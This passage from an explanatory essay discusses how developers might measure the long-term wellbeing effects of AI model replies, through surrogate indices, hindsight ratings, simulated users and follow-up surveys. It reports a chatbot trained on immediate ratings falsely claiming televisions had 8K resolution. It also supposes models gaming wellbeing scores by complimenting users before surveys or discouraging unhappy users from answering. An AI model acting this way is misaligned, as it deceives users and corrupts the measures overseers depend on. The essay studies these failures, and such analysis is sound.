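4. When it wants to test a new style of reply, it randomly assigns people to the old or new style, collects only the early answers, and puts them into the formula. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

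Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment in California with nine years of data. They found that employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on average employment. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the long-term data, a reduction that would otherwise take about 2.4 times as many participants. It was smaller because the formula leaves out changes in later employment that are unrelated to the early results, such as job losses from a factory closing in year seven.

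*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method. First, the groups in the new experiment must differ systematically only in the tested change, which random assignment ensures. Second, the change must affect the later outcome only through the early measurements, an assumption called surrogacy. Once you know these measurements, also knowing which reply someone received doesn't help you predict how she will fare. Third, the early measurements must predict the later outcome equally well for the original volunteers and the people in the new experiment.

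Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail for an assistant. Suppose a warmer style raises the early score by 0.2 points, and each point on the early score goes with half a point of later wellbeing. The formula predicts a gain of 0.1. But the warmer style also makes people depend on the assistant, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.15 points by spring and does not show up in the early score. The true effect is a loss of 0.05. Testing a million users would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Adding an early measure of dependence to the formula could correct the error, but only if someone thought to include it and some of the original volunteers had become dependent.

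The formula can also mislead when it is based on observed differences between people. Those who feel good a week after talking to an assistant may have supportive families, and that support may be why they still feel good in spring. A style that raises the early score without changing anyone's family support will then improve later wellbeing less than the formula predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a worse case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the early measure but harms the later outcome. In an invented wellbeing example, a style raises the early score by 0.2 for 90% of users and leaves their later wellbeing unchanged. For the other 10%, it lowers the early score by 0.5 and later wellbeing by 1 point. The average early score rises by 0.13, but average later wellbeing falls by 0.1.

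### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms have used early measurements in this way for years. Typically, a platform uses a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to its ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that an effect rarely changes direction over time. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the outcome itself. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases.

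That is encouraging for developers who want to predict use. But the exceptions Sigerson and colleagues describe often involve the quality of what people see:

| What the platform did | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality checks, including one against clickbait, for a random group | Impressions rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
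| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the comparison group after three months |

A company that decided after a few weeks would have kept the clickbait. Flattery may well follow the same pattern, since it pleases people at first and they may only later notice that the advice was poor. But even the later effects in the table are effects on use. A user who can't stop watching counts as a success in both week one and year two, so the 95% agreement at Netflix isn't evidence that early measurements predict wellbeing.

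The experts preferred surrogates based on past experiments to those based on observed differences between people. A platform can look at many experiments and check whether changes that improved the early measure also improved the later one. But because both measurements come from the same people, the two effects can appear related even if the change did nothing. For example, a group that happens to contain more cheerful people will score higher on both measures. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random and take the early effect from one half and the later effect from the other, so that the same chance difference doesn't affect both estimates.

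However, this approach needs at least as many long experiments as there are early measurements in the formula, and few platforms have enough. Sigerson and colleagues say surrogates work well only for changes of the same kind, so a formula based on notifications may fail for rankings. An assistant's developer should probably not expect a formula based on advice about deadlines to work for advice about divorce. Short experiments also overrepresent frequent users. A permanent change, such as a new style of reply, keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works.

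Long-term data can also show whether decisions based on a surrogate are good. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predicted revenue with actual revenue after 18 months. From the second month on, the surrogate index's estimates of the effect were indistinguishable from the real effect. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months, however, did not detectably outperform the company's existing practice. Revenue is much easier to record than wellbeing because customers don't have to answer questions and the company stays in contact with those who are paying.

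### Rating advice after seeing what happens

People can also rate advice after they know how it turned out. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people's satisfaction with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell sharply once they learned what they had bought. Liang and colleagues think this happens because people who rate advice immediately have to predict its consequences, and the advice can influence their predictions. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that two of the three televisions had it, although none did. The false claim made her expect a good result, so she would have rated the chatbot highly.

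In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a real or simulated user reads a chatbot's reply and makes a decision. A language model serving as a "world model" then simulates what happens next, such as the user finding that the television they bought lacks 8K resolution. An evaluator rates the reply only after seeing this outcome, and the developer trains the chatbot on these ratings. The world model can make its prediction without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot can't improve the predicted outcome by exaggerating.

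In Liang's training runs, one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers and evaluators and also served as the world model. It produced 11,000 comparisons each for shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. As training on immediate ratings progressed, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose but the actual value of their choices fell. Both rose during training on hindsight ratings.

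The researchers also scored the choices of their 200 human shoppers. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. Shoppers averaged 0.43 with the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings and −0.16 with the other, which is worse than if they had all bought nothing.

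Although the chatbots had trained only on shopping, the hindsight version also improved on general tests. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while the immediate-rating version's score fell to 0.43. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, improved much less, from 0.685 to 0.667.

Shopping suits this method unusually well because a table listed every product's features, and the simulated outcome only had to agree with it. No such table exists for what will happen if the woman resigns. A world model's predictions would be guesses, and they might reflect inspirational articles about people who flourished after leaving bad jobs. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the world model's mistakes, since its replies don't affect them. But training can still exploit existing mistakes. If the world model is too optimistic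 about resignations, training would reward the assistant for encouraging people to resign, including those with no savings.

Using real outcomes would avoid this problem. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate an AI's response right after a conversation and again when something related happens. If a user discusses a trip with a chatbot and a hotel confirmation arrives two days later, BITE shows her the original conversation and asks whether she would still rate the response the same way. In a two-week trial, eight people gave both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Their ratings of trust in the response changed 40 times, 32 of them downward. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, and then one of them explained that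 it had been repealed.

This is weak evidence that trust usually falls. The researchers compared five kinds of rating, and this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result by luck would be 23%. Eight people can't represent users in general, and 69% of the conversations were about homework. BITE detects events through Gmail, so it would miss a resignation that the woman handed over in person. But the trial shows that people will reconsider a conversation when reminded of it at the right time.

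*Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model by giving it only the information available before an event, asking for a prediction, and scoring that prediction once the outcome is known. A second model judging the prediction would have no new evidence and might share the first model's biases. An assistant could use the method to learn to predict how people will rate their lives in three months. But it could correctly predict that people who resign at midnight will be unhappy three months later, and this wouldn't show whether resigning made them unhappier.

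### Practising on simulated users

Developers can also test an assistant on simulated users, which are language models that play the part of people. This costs little and hurts no one, and a developer can rerun the same conversation with a different reply, which is impossible with a real person. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulated users with a kind of Turing test to make them more realistic. Using a real user's history, a judge model scores how hard it is to tell the simulated message from one that the person might have written. The simulator learns to produce messages that earn high scores. Wang and colleagues found that this worked better than training it to reproduce the person's actual message.

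A simulated user can sound like a real one without reacting like one, so *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also checks whether simulated users criticize the assistant at the same points as real users, using 4,000 conversations the simulators were not trained on. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) points out that a description of a user may look reasonable but omit what is needed to reproduce her behaviour. Its remedy is to simulate the conversation, have a judge compare it with the real one, and revise the description accordingly, several times if necessary.

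All these methods compare what simulated and real people type, so they can't show whether a simulator captures feelings that people hide. A simulator that answers "I'm fine, just tired" would exactly match what the woman typed, whether or not it represented her as sad. The conversation also contains no record of the following months, so a simulated user's life in spring is only a plausible continuation generated by the language model.

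Simulated users are least reliable for unusual people, because language models' predictions of how people feel cluster too closely around the average. Suppose that encouraging people to take a risk helps 95 users in 100 by 0.1 points and harms the other five by 3 points, perhaps because they have debts or a history of depression. The average effect is a loss of about 0.06 points, but if every simulated user resembles the 95, the test will show a gain of 0.1. Simulating people with debts would help only if the developer already knew that debt mattered and the simulator could predict how people in debt react. Simulated users can therefore help a developer find problems to fix before release, such as an assistant flattering a user into a bad decision, but a test that finds no problems doesn't show that the assistant is safe for everyone.

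### Acting while still uncertain

Even with these methods, an assistant will often have to reply without knowing much about how its reply will affect the person. It can still use general evidence about what tends to help people. Losing a job lowers life satisfaction by around 0.4 points on average, so it would be sensible to ask the woman whether she has another job lined up. The average may not apply to her, though, since choosing to leave may feel very different from being dismissed. A developer should also give the assistant accurate figures, because language models tend to exaggerate how unhappy unemployment makes people.

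An assistant can also favour steps that the person can reverse. It might draft the resignation letter tonight and suggest that she reread it in the morning before sending it, because she can't easily take it back once her manager has read it. Waiting also gives her time to learn more. But an assistant that always recommended waiting would sometimes prolong serious harm, for example if her manager is harassing her.

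If an assistant can't follow up with a user, it can try to involve someone who can. A friend can call her at the end of the week, a trade union representative can find out how much notice she has to give, and a doctor can ask in a month whether she is sleeping. These people will see at least some of the consequences and can correct bad advice. But the assistant usually won't learn whether she contacted any of them, and some users have nobody to call. A developer could also use referrals mainly to avoid blame, and if every sad message produces the same telephone number, users will learn to ignore it.

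The more serious the possible harm, the less certain an assistant should need to be before it acts. Let H be the size of that harm, and C the harm done by an unnecessary intervention. Assuming that the intervention works, the assistant should intervene when the probability of the possible harm is above C ÷ (C + H). This threshold is 50% if C and H are equal, and 5% if H is 19 times as large as C. Gentler interventions have lower thresholds because C is smaller. A slight suspicion may justify a quick question about how the user is coping, but refusing to continue the conversation requires much better evidence.

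*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided attachment, such as a fan's to a film star. After each message, the system prompted Claude five times to judge whether such a relationship was developing between the user and the chatbot. The table shows how many conversations the system would have blocked under three rules.

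| Votes needed to block | Parasocial (10) | Only sycophantic (10) | Neither (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| At least three | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| At least one | 10 | 9 | 3 |

The strictest rule made no mistakes, but Claude had also written all 30 conversations and probably found its own examples of parasocial relationships easy to recognize. Real attachments are likely to be less obvious. The paper prefers the strict rule because a false alarm disrupts a harmless conversation, while the system can still catch a missed case after the next message. That reasoning makes sense for an attachment that grows over weeks, but waiting for another message is too risky when someone may harm herself that night.

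### The proposal for a wellbeing mode

Anderson and colleagues propose an optional wellbeing mode that would combine several of these ideas. Besides the coach, users could choose a concierge that does what they ask or a collaborator that thinks with them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, referring to the user's own goals. It would also look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance or worsening sleep. It might first point out a pattern, then challenge the user more firmly, and suggest outside help only if the problem seemed serious.

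Days or weeks later, the developer would ask volunteers how they were doing, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and questions about the particular decision. Anderson and colleagues would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train it on them only after checking that the answers measured what they should.

They illustrate why this matters with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about somebody's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply once. Over several weeks, the same reply may keep the user from admitting that the other person isn't interested, but a system that scores each reply separately will never penalize it. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal that might:

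| Signal | What it rewards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Markers in single replies (cheapest) | Replies that, for example, encourage the user to consider another person's view | Someone must show that the markers lead to better outcomes |
| A model that predicts how a conversation will turn out | Replies that improve the predicted outcome | The prediction may be wrong, and someone must still define a good outcome |
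| Comparisons of whole conversations (most expensive) | Conversations that end in less regret or greater clarity | The developer must collect outcomes over a long time |

The first two are surrogates, so they can fail in the same way as the early score for the warmer style. A coach that always asks about the other person's view might score well on the marker while exhausting its users. The third is closest to what matters, but people can feel clear about a decision that turns out badly, so this comparison would also need later answers.

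Some people object that a challenging assistant would annoy users, and Anderson and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose that mode. Others think product design is enough, such as adding a coach button to an existing model. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained to please will keep working against its instructions to coach. That is plausible, but they don't test it. A developer could do so fairly easily by comparing a model instructed to coach with one trained to coach.

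Making the mode optional also makes its effects harder to measure. People who choose a coach probably already want to change something in their lives, so they may do better than other users even if the coach is useless. The developer could solve this by randomly giving some volunteers the mode now and others in six months. Reaching the people who most need to be challenged would be harder, since someone who relies on an assistant's praise is unlikely to switch that praise off.

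### What developers measure now

The companies' documents describe measures of use and of what people write more often than measures of how people are doing. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares more about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for than about how long they spend there. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. But people may return to a product that gives them very little, as Kleinberg and colleagues show with a model.

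In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Sharma and colleagues likewise searched Claude conversations for signs of distorted beliefs and regret. Such measures can reveal warning signs in millions of conversations, but they miss people who are harmed without showing it in what they type. OpenAI also helped run the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which asked people directly about loneliness and dependence. A company would have to run a similar trial for each important update to learn how new models affect people.

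Denton and colleagues report that some recommendation platforms have tried to build wellbeing measures from direct user feedback, but consider the problem unsolved. A developer could also ask a panel of volunteers the same questions every few months. The long-term results would usually come too late to change the model being studied, but they could inform the next one.

### Privacy, paternalism and manipulation

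To learn how a system's advice turned out, its developer has to connect what a user said in a private conversation with how she felt months later. A record that she was miserable in March and left her job in April could embarrass her or hurt her prospects if it leaked, so she has good reason to refuse to share this information. BITE reduces the risk by keeping her browsing history on her computer. When it asks about a conversation, it shows her the relevant period and lets her decide whether to share her history from that period only. Anderson and colleagues also want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little information as possible. But the more people refuse, the less representative the answers are, and people in serious trouble may be especially likely to refuse.

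A wellbeing score also requires somebody to decide what counts as doing well. If it measures life satisfaction, it may rate advice to stay in a dull, safe job above advice to do something difficult that the woman believes in. Anderson and colleagues think that letting her see the mode's goal and leave the mode answers most of the charge of paternalism. They concede that labels and default settings still steer people, and that someone should check those too. Without a wellbeing score, a model trained on thumbs-ups still steers people towards whatever they enjoy hearing.

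A model trained to raise wellbeing scores may learn to raise them without improving anyone's life. It could end the week's last conversation with a compliment just before the survey, or keep reminding the woman how much worse off other people are until she reports a 6 instead of a 4. It could also discourage unhappy users from answering. Sigerson and colleagues give a simpler example from online platforms. If people active after seven days tend to stay for two months, a team can raise the seven-day figure by notifying everyone on day seven, but the figure will then stop predicting who stays. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), which trains a system on simulated reactions, warns that developers could use such rewards to encourage addictive behaviour.

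Both a thumbs-up and a wellbeing score can mislead, but a system that tries to raise the wellbeing score might interfere more deeply, because the score covers the person's whole life. It could do so by changing what she expects from her job or friends. Like the ratings in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, the score would not show whether she would have agreed to that influence.

Developers can reduce the danger by keeping some measures out of training and using them only to check the finished model. An outside group could run these checks, ask questions the developer hasn't seen, and look at behaviour as well as answers. The checks still provide limited protection if the developer tests many versions and releases the one with the best score. Suppose it compares 20 versions that have no effect on wellbeing, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02 points. The best of the 20 will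 typically appear to raise wellbeing by about 0.04 points. The developer can find out whether the gain is real by testing that version again on new people, but their answers will take several more months.
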